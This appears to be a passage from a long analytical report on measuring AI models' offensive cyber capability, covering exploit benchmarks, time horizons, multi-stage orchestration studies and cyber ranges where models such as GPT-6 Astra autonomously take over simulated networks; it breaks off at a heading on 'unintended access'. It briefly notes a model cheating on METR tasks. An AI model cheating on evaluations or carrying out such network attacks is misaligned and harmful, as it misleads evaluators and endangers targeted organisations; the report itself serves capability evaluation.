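This correction does not explain Astra's 61-point drop, since a perfect score presumably leaves no steps incomplete. Other differences between the tests might explain it. The newer test also uses official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of its 20 flaws may not allow a full exploit under the test's conditions. With so few flaws, sampling error alone could move the result by about 20 points either way. That is too little to account for the drop, so either several of the new flaws were much harder or unexploitable, or Astra had an advantage on the old ones.

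Lee and Brumley guarded against memorised answers by having their grader change the memory layout every round, so an exploit copied with fixed addresses fails. In the attempts they examined, models seemed to recall general methods rather than finished exploits, but Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. They published the benchmark's code and the records of the public models' attempts. A model trained after May 2026 could have learned from those records, so publication probably raised the risk of contamination.

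Astra does not rely entirely on memory. During the newer test, it found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. To measure how much memory contributes, testers would need old and new flaws of similar difficulty, graded the same way.

Both scores are relevant to risk. The score on newer flaws better indicates what a model could do against an organisation that installs patches promptly. But many organisations don't, and the NCSC found that the attackers it observed exploited no new weaknesses. If Marlock's browser is two years out of date, an exploit the model remembered can do as much harm as one it worked out.

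### Task length in human time

Because success rates can't exceed 100%, AISI also measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. To set the length of each task in the narrow suite, AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the tasks and records how often it succeeds.

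Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the results can be summarised by a falling curve. The usual choice in this kind of work is a logistic curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. A hypothetical model with *h* at 60 minutes and *k* at 1 succeeds on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is therefore one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If *k* were 2, the 50% horizon would stay the same but the 80% horizon would double to 30 minutes. A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate used to define it.

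AISI uses an 80% success threshold. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if the model has a budget of 2.5 million tokens and the tasks resemble those in the suite.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that this 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months for the best models, compared with 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the older rate and about 5.9-fold at the newer one. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. This agreement fits the idea that a general ability drives progress in both fields.

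By May 2026, AISI had few tasks left that were hard enough for this method. The longest task in its suite takes an expert 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and there are few human timings for those six. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. Testers need tasks that a model sometimes fails to find the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%. AISI therefore could not use this suite to determine how far the two models had exceeded the earlier trend.

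Without the token cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The cap also lets AISI compare models across years, but it understates what newer models can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, 40 times the cap. Because of the cap, the horizon partly measures token efficiency. A new model that solves the same problems with half the tokens can get a longer horizon even if its predecessor could do everything it can, given a larger budget. That efficiency helps an attacker who pays by the token, but it is different from greater skill.

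Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes an AISI collection of 95 CTF tasks at four difficulty levels. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert level, yet it almost never failed the six longest tasks in the narrow suite. The two sets may not contain the same tasks, but the results fit AISI's caution that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard.

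A time horizon is based on how long a human expert needs for a task, not how fast the model works. The model might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes or in two days, and AISI records the same success as long as it stays within its token limit. OpenAI sells a fast mode for Astra that runs the same model up to twice as quickly at twice the price, and switching it on should leave a token-limited horizon about the same.

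Lee and Brumley did not limit clock time, for a similar reason. Among models that reached the same stage of an exploit, the number of turns differed by a factor of about two at most, but clock time differed by a factor of more than ten, partly because some companies' servers were slower. Turns are therefore a fairer basis for comparing models. But a defender at Marlock has to respond in clock time, and has longer to do so if the attacking model runs on a slow server.

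### The case for the short tests

Low cost is one advantage of these tests. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on ExploitGym, or about $31,000 for all 898 tasks. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt on ExploitBench, or roughly $25,000 for three attempts at each flaw. Those are small sums for a company that trains frontier models, and nobody has to watch the attempts. Smaller models cost far less, under a dollar per attempt in two cases.

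These benchmarks are also repeatable. ExploitBench fixes the version of every piece of software in its test environment and grades by rule, so the same exploit should get the same result next year. This lets testers change one thing at a time. When Lee and Brumley added reminders during the attempt, the number of tasks on which GPT-5.5 gained partial control rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to 8. Such an effect would be much harder to isolate in a long campaign, where one early choice affects everything after it.

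Comparisons between models are reliable only when the test conditions match, and these can differ between announcements. Neowin reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, but OpenAI reported in November that the later GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%. The newer model may have been worse, but a change in the time limit or the scaffold seems more likely.

A campaign may also need the skills these tests measure, for example when an attacker has no stolen password and needs an exploit to get in.

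Some evidence also suggests that the short tests rank models in the same order as longer ones. It comes mostly from comparisons of closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) summarises AISI's results on 70 narrow tasks, where the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed most like a closed model released 4.3 months earlier. On one of AISI's cyber ranges, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier on both, though somewhat closer on the narrow tasks.

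A joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, allows a more direct comparison. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same models on ExploitBench and a 32-step range. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the range on average. Kimi K3 scored 32% and reached step 17, and the leading American models scored 76% and reached step 28.5. Both tests rank the models in the same order, which counts against Premise 3. However, there are only three data points, and the gap between the American models and the others is so wide that almost any test would have shown it.

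The scores were a worse guide to what Kimi K3 could finish. It produced no full exploit on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, yet it completed the entire network range in one of ten attempts. This is possible because the range is weakly defended and its designers deliberately left open a route to the goal, while ExploitBench's target is one of the best-protected programs in common use. Irregular's claim that isolated tests underestimate risk, which seemed backwards earlier, can therefore hold when the isolated task is harder than anything the campaign requires.

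## Orchestration: connecting stages across many machines

Weak defences explain part of Kimi K3's success on the network range, but an attacker also has to move from one machine to the next and know what to do there. Orchestration means connecting such stages and recovering when one fails.

Two invented tasks help distinguish orchestration from length and difficulty. The first is a puzzle in which a security expert needs twelve hours to work out how a single program checks its password. It has many steps, each dependent on the last, but the expert has the whole program from the start and never has to look anywhere else. The second is a short attack at Marlock Pumps by someone who already controls the sales laptop. A password on the laptop opens a file server, and the design server accepts connections only from that file server. The attack might take an expert forty minutes, and no single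 action is hard, but the expert has to realize that a password from one machine could be useful on another, remember which account it belongs to, look at the network again from the file server, and keep control of both machines while working on the third.

The puzzle takes a person eighteen times as long as the Marlock attack but needs far less orchestration, so the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much orchestration it needs. METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. METR is especially unsure of this figure because it rises above 270 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as successes. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the same model had "clear limitations" in orchestration and succeeded in 28%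 of its attempts at multi-stage attacks. Irregular gives no expert times for those attacks, though, so they may simply have been longer.

To separate orchestration from skill at single steps, a tester could run the Marlock attack in two ways. In the first, the tester grades each stage separately and gives the agent whatever the earlier stages should have produced, such as the password and the name of its account. In the second, the agent starts on the laptop and has to carry everything forward itself. Some drop in performance is expected in the second version, because a long chain offers more chances to fail. An agent that does well at the separate stages is weak at orchestration if its performance on the whole attack drops much further than that.

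Planning on paper is different again, because the model doesn't have to respond when something goes wrong. It may list a sensible sequence of stages and still not know what to do when a password fails. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines knowledge questions with CTF tasks and cyber ranges, found "a pronounced gap between conceptual knowledge and adaptive capability".

Connecting stages is hard even for the people who build test networks. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 239 known flaws that an agent could exploit one at a time, and used software to combine them into three-machine attacks. Only 4% of random combinations worked from end to end. When the software first checked what each attack needed and what it would give the attacker, 60% worked. An attack that only lets someone read files, for example, doesn't help if the next one requires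 the ability to run commands.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If the steps of an attack are independent and an agent completes each one with probability *p*, it completes all *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. At 95% per step, an agent would complete a 32-step campaign about 19% of the time (0.95^32).

If the agent can retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, it gets stuck only when both attempts fail, which happens at 0.25% of steps. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is then 0.9975^32, or about 92%. Allowing one retry per step therefore has the same effect as cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.25%.

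The retry is so valuable only because the calculation assumes it has a fresh 95% chance. In general, if *r* is the chance of recovering after a failure:

chance of finishing = (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)^*n*

With *p* at 95% and 32 steps, the agent finishes 92% of its attacks when *r* is 95%, 44% when *r* is 50%, and 19% when *r* is zero. Retrying does not help an agent that repeats its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues saw this in 77 attacks that had failed during construction. Giving the agent 100 more turns rescued 14, while a retry guided by a diagnosis of the failure rescued 31.

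Real steps are not independent, so the simple calculation can be much too pessimistic. An agent that does everything right on 19 networks out of 20 and everything wrong on the other one also averages 95% success per step, but it finishes 95% of its attacks instead of 19%. A tester who knows only the average can't tell this agent from one whose steps fail independently. The tester would also have to know whether failures have shared causes, such as a type of system that the model can't handle.

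Real networks also have alternative routes. If two separate routes led to Marlock's designs, and the agent had an independent 19% chance on each, it would reach the designs about 35% of the time. But it would have to recognise that the first route was a dead end and still remember what it had learned about the other.

### Irregular's three suites

Premise 3 holds that scores on single skills do not predict the rest well. Irregular can test this more directly than most, since it runs the same models on three sets of tests. Its Atomic Challenges are 22 narrow tasks in network attack, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion (avoiding detection by security tools). FrontierCyber uses current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws, and the model must reach a fixed objective on each. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the tests set an objective because a flaw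 may be useless to an attacker if the product never runs the flawed code.

The CyScenarioBench suite tests orchestration. Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents, which it maps as attack trees that show the possible routes and what each step requires. It then builds new environments that it keeps private, some with monitoring tools and simulated employees. The testers record wrong turns and dead ends as well as success, although Irregular says its measurement of how errors build up is still coarse.

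The figures below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

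The atomic scores alone showed a good model getting slightly better, but not the doubling in multi-stage attacks. This looks like support for Premise 3, but outside evasion the atomic scores had hardly any room to rise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had already reported that the older GPT-5.5 solved every atomic challenge.

FrontierCyber scores still had room to rise, and they rose along with CyScenarioBench scores. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, allow a fair comparison of rises from different starting points. Between Sol and Astra, the odds of success grew about 3.5-fold on FrontierCyber and 3.9-fold on CyScenarioBench. FrontierCyber mostly concerns one product at a time, so a hard enough test can apparently track progress in multi-stage attacks without including any. Premise 3 seems to conflate two faults in a test, being isolated and being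 too easy, and the second caused the problem here.

The doubling on CyScenarioBench does not prove that Astra became better at orchestration in particular, either, because an ordinary gain in reliability at each step could be enough to produce it. In a chain of 12 independent steps, an agent whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 96% improves from 28% to 61% overall, which is close to what Irregular observed. Irregular does not publish the number of steps in its scenarios, so the 12 steps are an assumption.

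Evasion, the exception, stayed flat while success in the scenarios doubled, so better evasion cannot explain the gain. Perhaps few of the scenarios penalize easily detected activity. If so, a rising CyScenarioBench score is weak evidence that a model could stay hidden in a well-monitored network.

The evidence covers only two models from one developer and about ten scenarios. Irregular designed the tests and worked with OpenAI on the assessment, but neither role gives it an obvious reason to want results on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench to rise and fall together, since its case for selling scenario tests would be stronger if they didn't.

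### What Incalmo separated

Taking some of the work away from models can help show why they fail at multi-stage attacks. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold in which the model only plans. It chooses among five tasks: scan a network, move to another host, gain higher privileges, search a host for information, and take data out. Ordinary programs carry out the task. Other software records every host and credential found and works out which routes are open.

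Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested this on MHBench, their set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each and no defenders. One network is modelled on the 2017 Equifax breach, in which attackers entered through web servers, found credentials there and used them to copy data from 48 databases. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 captured at least one important asset in 37 of the 40 networks. With a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, the same model did so in 3. This standard is lenient, because capturing one asset in any of five attempts counted as success. Incalmo captured at least half of the assets in only 21 networks.

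Without Incalmo, 47% to 90% of the models' actions were irrelevant, depending on the model and network, and the models carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant ones incorrectly. They also kept the output of every command in their context. In one run, a single command added more than 30,000 characters of file paths, which probably made it harder for the model to keep track of its plan.

Two of the experiments in *Incalmo* complicate the view that the models could already orchestrate and only needed help with the technical details. Anthropic came close to this view of its older Sonnet 3.5, which could supply the strategy once the toolkit handled the lower-level actions.

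In one version, the researchers replaced the five large tasks with 19 smaller prewritten actions, such as reading a file. Ten models tried this version on ten networks, and none captured a single asset. Even with ready-made actions, the models could not assemble a stage, so some of the difficulty lay in combining the actions.

The other experiment used three networks and replaced some or all of the programs that carry out the five tasks with agents running on Sonnet 3.5. When the researchers replaced only the program for moving between hosts, the attack still succeeded on all three networks. When they replaced all five programs, it failed on all three. This is roughly what the chain model predicts, since an attack is much more likely to succeed with one unreliable link than with five. It also fits Premise 3, because a test of the movement agent alone would have looked encouraging.

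By comparison, the planner did fairly well without direct access to the records and the route-finder, succeeding on one to five fewer networks out of ten, depending on the model. So "planning" with Incalmo includes a good deal of help from software, and the 37 networks show what a model and a well-designed scaffold can do together.

The results also show that failures are far from independent. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks and in none on 3. These counts allow an overall success rate of at most 88%. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, about 21 networks would have shown five successes, and almost certainly none would have shown five failures. All 3 failed networks required one scan from outside and another from inside. The planner did not seem to understand that a network looks different from different machines, so more attempts would probably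 not have helped.

Newer models need the toolkit less. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the Equifax simulation in two of five trials with only standard tools, but without the toolkit it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tested. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) later tested two models on eight MHBench networks, and only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain an attack.

### Three machines in a row

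RangeBench, the test set that Jiang and colleagues built with RangeFactory, lets researchers compare one step with a whole chain in the same run. It has 1,148 networks based on 287 distinct attack chains, each in four sizes. Every chain runs through three vulnerable machines, and an agent can reach each machine only from the one before. The researchers gave each model one attempt per network, limited to 300 turns and one hour. In the main test, they told the models which services to attack and which known flaws those services had.

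The table's last column, calculated from the first, gives the share of runs that would have reached the third machine if each machine had been as hard as the first and independent of the others.

| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Expected from the first machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 19% |
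| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 9% |

Jiang and colleagues stress that between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that took the first machine failed later, which they call a "sustained-compromise gap". The gap is real, but it is smaller than we would expect if all three machines were equally hard and the outcome at each were independent. This is probably because some causes of failure affect the whole run. Refusals count as failures, for example, so a model that refuses at the start fails on all three machines, while runs that get past the first machine have already avoided this problem. The failures at later machines are therefore weak evidence that going deeper into a network is especially hard.

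The four models also rank in the same order on the first machine as on the full chain, which counts against Premise 3. The relative gaps between them differ, however. GPT-5.6 Luna compromised the first machine 60% as often as Kimi K3 but finished the chain only 42% as often.

When the researchers gave Kimi K3 only an entry address and an objective, its success over the full chain fell from 55.7% to 15.4%. Adding a map of the network raised it only to 20.1%. In a larger collection of Kimi K3's runs, about three quarters of those that took the first machine went on to finish when the model knew which flaws to use, compared with about a third when it didn't. Once the model was inside, working out what to attack next seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the attack itself, although Jiang and colleagues caution that naming a public flaw may also help a model recall how to exploit it.

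Larger networks mainly made the agents waste effort. As the number of visible machines grew from about 7 to about 50, success fell by roughly ten points for every model, while the number of actions rose by 51% to 74%. Time limits probably caused some of that fall, since GLM-5.2's median run on the largest networks took an hour. RangeBench also tests only part of orchestration. Its intended attacks are linear, so agents have fewer choices to make between routes than they would when attacking a company like Marlock.

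### Where agents get stuck

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, tested an agent in a simulated company network with no active defender and varied how much planning the agent had to do. In some runs, an expert gave it an ordered list of subtasks. In others, it wrote its own list from a general objective, or had to explore first and decide on its objectives as it went. If choosing and ordering the stages were the main difficulty, the agent should do well with the expert's list.

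The expert's list helped in one scenario. With it, the agents' main weakness was usually getting commands right. When they had to write their own lists, planning became the main weakness of all four models the researchers compared most closely. But in a scenario with ten subtasks, no agent reached the last three, even with the expert's list.

The agents often failed to learn from what had gone wrong. Five language models judged the full record of each run, and for the four main models, 92 of the 115 verdicts were that the agent had not meaningfully adapted. When the agents retried, they tended to keep the assumption that had caused the failure. For instance, they would assume that one account's credentials also worked for a different account, and when that failed, they would try again with another tool. In the chain model, retries like these leave *r* close to zero. Among the exceptions was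 a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 gave up on a method that wasn't working, switched to a different one and reached the objective.

The part of the system that checked each result sometimes marked a step as successful on too little evidence. For example, it might treat a program starting as proof that the program had connected back to the attacker. This can do more harm than an ordinary failure, because the agent has no reason to retry a step marked as successful.

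Lohrasbi and colleagues analysed only the best run from each set-up, so their study shows what still goes wrong in good runs but not how often it happens. The models that carried out the runs were from 2025 or earlier, and no human experts checked the judges' verdicts.

Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, found similar trouble on a 46-host network built for a large cyber defence exercise. They ran two agent systems, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, three times each. Both explored the network well, but neither reached lateral movement. Only one broke in, and it lost its connection eight times across its three runs. Each time, it repeated the same break-in and went back to exploring, whereas a skilled tester would first have made the access stable. Infrastructure problems ended the runs after 2 to 5.5 hours, so the agents might have got further with more time.

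### Whether orchestration is a general skill

Keeping notes, testing assumptions and abandoning a bad plan are useful in almost any long job, which supports the view that orchestration is a general agent skill and needs no special cyber tests. Consistent with this view, The Decoder reports that AISI sees the cyber gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as a by-product of broader improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

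General coding agents also do surprisingly well. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, two of them scored 72 and 69 with only simple prompts. Those scores were higher than most of the 13 specialised attack scaffolds achieved, although one of those scaffolds reached 90. The system that broke into Tung and colleagues' network was also a general coding agent, while the one that failed to get in was built for attacks.

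AISI's rankings show the same pattern. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored within three points of each other on expert-level narrow tasks, well ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were also the first two models to finish AISI's 32-step range.

Irregular itself treats orchestration as a fairly small part of what makes an attack difficult. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for rating how hard a scenario would be for a person, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The designers rate each step (*s*) and give orchestration a single rating (*o*) for the whole scenario:

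difficulty = *o*/5 + ln(e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + … + e^*s*ₙ − (*n* − 1))

The hardest step contributes most of the total score, and orchestration adds at most about two points. In Irregular's example, a ten-step imitation of a Russian espionage group, the hardest step scores 3.4. Orchestration scores 4.2 but contributes only 0.84 to the total of 5.4, and the scenario would count as medium difficulty without it. But the scale is roughly exponential, so 0.84 points could mean that the attack is about twice as hard. The two-point limit is Irregular's current best estimate of the added difficulty for people. Orchestration may be relatively harder for models.

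The agents' mistakes count against the general-skill reading. An agent has to know something about networks to realise that a scan from inside may show what a scan from outside missed, or that a password belongs to only one account. Tung and colleagues report that both of their systems kept track of what they had learned during reconnaissance, but both went wrong on decisions that experienced testers make almost without thinking, such as when to try an exploit instead of assuming that it won't work. A general agent test or a CTF task on a single machine could miss these gaps.

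Published comparisons cover only a few models at a time, but so far they suggest that a hard single-target test can usually show which of two models is the better attacker. It is much less informative about whether either model can finish an attack, which also depends on how well the agent recovers from its mistakes and how much of the orchestration its scaffold handles. To find out, a developer has to run whole attacks.

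## Simulated networks as an alternative test

A cyber range lets a tester run a whole attack without harming anyone. To test a model against Marlock Pumps, for instance, engineers would build a copy of the company's network out of virtual machines (computers simulated in software). They would put an agent on the copy of the sales laptop, tell it to take over the design server, and leave it alone until it succeeded or used up its tokens. AISI has published results for three named ranges: The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy.

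### How a range test runs

The designers first decide where the attack starts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that attacks on its earlier ranges begin at the point of initial network access, so the agent does not have to break in from outside. At Marlock, the agent would start in control of the sales laptop. A good result therefore doesn't show that the model could have got in by itself.

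The designers also need a goal they can check. In The Last Ones, the agent has to take over the whole network. In Zero Energy, it has to gain administrator control over one part of the network, which it proves by recovering a secret belonging to the administrator's account. A range can therefore end with a hidden string, as a CTF task does, but the agent has to work its way across a network to reach it.

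Many attempts fail, so testers also record how far each one got. The Last Ones has 32 steps, which TechInformed describes as checkpoints along a largely sequential path. An agent that gets stuck after step 20 still receives credit for 20 steps. The step count is a rough measure because some steps may be much harder than others.

AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It runs several attempts because the same model can finish on one and get stuck early on the next. It then reports the share of attempts that reached the goal and the average number of steps completed.

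Running a range is fairly cheap. A 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85. Ten attempts therefore cost about $850, far less than a full run of ExploitGym with GPT-5.5. Building a range is probably the larger expense, and AISI took five months to build Zero Energy.

### The Last Ones

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, presents a cyber range called The Last Ones as a first step towards measuring attacks that take dozens of steps across many hosts. The range simulates a small company network with about 20 hosts in four subnets. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network.

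The designers deliberately built a route to the goal into the network. The network has no active defender or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty for the agent. AISI has called the network both "weakly defended" and "undefended", and the second description seems more accurate.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April, and GPT-5.5 was the second. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI gave the figure as 3 of 10 in a May post and did not explain the change. In the table of model results, GPT-5.5's average comes from a chart reproduced by The Decoder, and Kimi K3's comes from the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI (2026).

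| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | About 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Both models' failed attempts got further on average than we would expect if all 32 steps were equally hard and independent. The April version of Mythos Preview completed three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps over all ten, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps ((220 − 96) / 7). Under the equal-difficulty assumption, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would get each step right about 96% of the time, and its failed attempts would end after about 12 steps on average. For Kimi K3, the same calculation predicts about 10 steps, but its failed attempts averaged about 15.

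Both models failed later than we would expect if all steps were equally hard, most likely because the early steps are easy and a few harder ones later stop most attempts. If so, a model's chance of finishing depends less on its average accuracy than on whether it can get past those harder steps. This would also explain why a modest rise in average steps completed can come with a large change in the number of complete attacks. Opus 4.6 averaged only six fewer steps than Mythos Preview but never completed an attack.

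The later version of Mythos Preview was a newer checkpoint, a copy of the same model saved later in its development. Shah (2026) noted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI published its results about a month after the model's launch. A rise from three successes to six in ten attempts could be due to chance, but the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the April version could not. AISI concludes that large gains in capability do not always come with a new model release, so a developer that tests an early checkpoint and releases a later one could underestimate the model.

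In April, AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, vulnerable company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. Attackers often have to go through ordinary office computers to reach such equipment, and Cooling Tower includes both the office computers and the control system.

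The April version of Mythos Preview failed to finish the range. AISI found that the model got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, so the attempts provided little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. A pass/fail result would not have shown where the model got stuck, which is a good reason to record where each attempt ends.

The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 did not complete it. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones twice as often, so Cooling Tower was probably harder for it, though both counts are small. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower lacked an active defender and a penalty for setting off alarms.

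### Open-weight models on ranges

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after release or monitor how people use it. In mid-2026, AISI tested two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on The Last Ones. It also gave them its narrow tasks and looked for closed models with similar results.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both did worse on the range, The Last Ones, than we would expect from their scores on the narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, but got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but on the range it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that AISI places behind the frontier.

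This is some of the best evidence so far for Premise 3. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 performed similarly on single skills but not across a network. The difference in token budgets is unlikely to explain this, because each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI allowed 50 million tokens for each narrow task instead of the 2.5 million in the main comparison. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow ones because it has few ranges, although it saw broadly the same pattern on its others. It also did little to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, which may have lowered their results slightly.

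It's less clear why they fell behind. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI points out that a model may stall like this because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long attack going. An exploit benchmark could reveal the first problem but not the second. A tester could tell them apart by starting GLM-5.2 at step 12 with everything the earlier steps should have produced.

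Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the first open-weight model in these tests to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in one of ten attempts. Its lag behind closed models depends on the measure. Mythos Preview had first finished the range about three months earlier. By average steps, Kimi K3 (17) was closest to Opus 4.6 (16), which came out about five months before it. A single success is a very uncertain basis for measuring a lag, and the joint assessment was preliminary.

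Irregular found a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses in the same model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 kept track of an attack across several systems and recovered from failed approaches. GLM-5.2 often got through reconnaissance or an early exploit but solved none of the challenges in the same suite. Against the real products in FrontierCyber, however, Kimi K3 had no verified successes. It can apparently connect the stages of an attack when each is fairly easy, but it struggles to find its own way into a well-built system. A network with strong defences and no planted attack path would require both abilities.

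DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the cheapest of these models, at an estimated $1.19 per full-length attempt, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for the two Opus models. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. A low price is of little use to an attacker if the model always stalls at the same point, but it could matter a great deal if the model sometimes gets past it.

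### Zero Energy

In April, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models. It built Zero Energy as a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the range as having stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack path. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by AISI's cyber team, the aim is to test whether a model can find and exploit an attack path on its own in a network that experts have tried to secure.

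The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate sections for office work, management and research, and the agent has to gain control of the research section. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the protections, including a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted traffic inside the network, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that looks for malicious activity and can block it.

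AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents received only the objective and had no human help during the runs.

A failure is harder to interpret when no path has been planted. The designers of The Last Ones know that a route exists, so an agent that makes no progress has missed something. Nobody could be sure beforehand that Zero Energy had a route, so if all three models had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were weak or the network was secure. The Astra models showed that a route existed, so Sol's failure is now stronger evidence about its ability, though AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

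Using simulated networks that may have no solution also makes the test more like a real attack, where the attacker cannot be sure that a way through exists. An agent that assumes every network has a solution may do well on puzzles but waste days on a real company's network that it cannot breach.

#### What the Astra models did

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the models' work as "original and experimental security research". The models treated the network as an open problem, formed hypotheses about how its systems behaved, and designed experiments to test them. They also combined what they had learned on different systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its ranges before and takes it as a sign of stronger problem-solving.

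The range was new as well as the models, which could also explain the result. The Last Ones has a weak route that an agent can follow with known methods, so earlier models may have been capable of some of this research but never needed it there. But Sol faced the same network as the Astra models and failed every time, so the Astra models probably had an ability that Sol lacked, or had much more of it.

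This behaviour also makes it harder to separate skill from orchestration. The Astra models had to work out how individual hardened systems behaved and then use what they learned from one against another. A success count does not show which of these abilities Sol lacked. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra had been well ahead of Sol on both hard single targets and multi-stage scenarios, so either gap could account for the result.

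#### The unintended access

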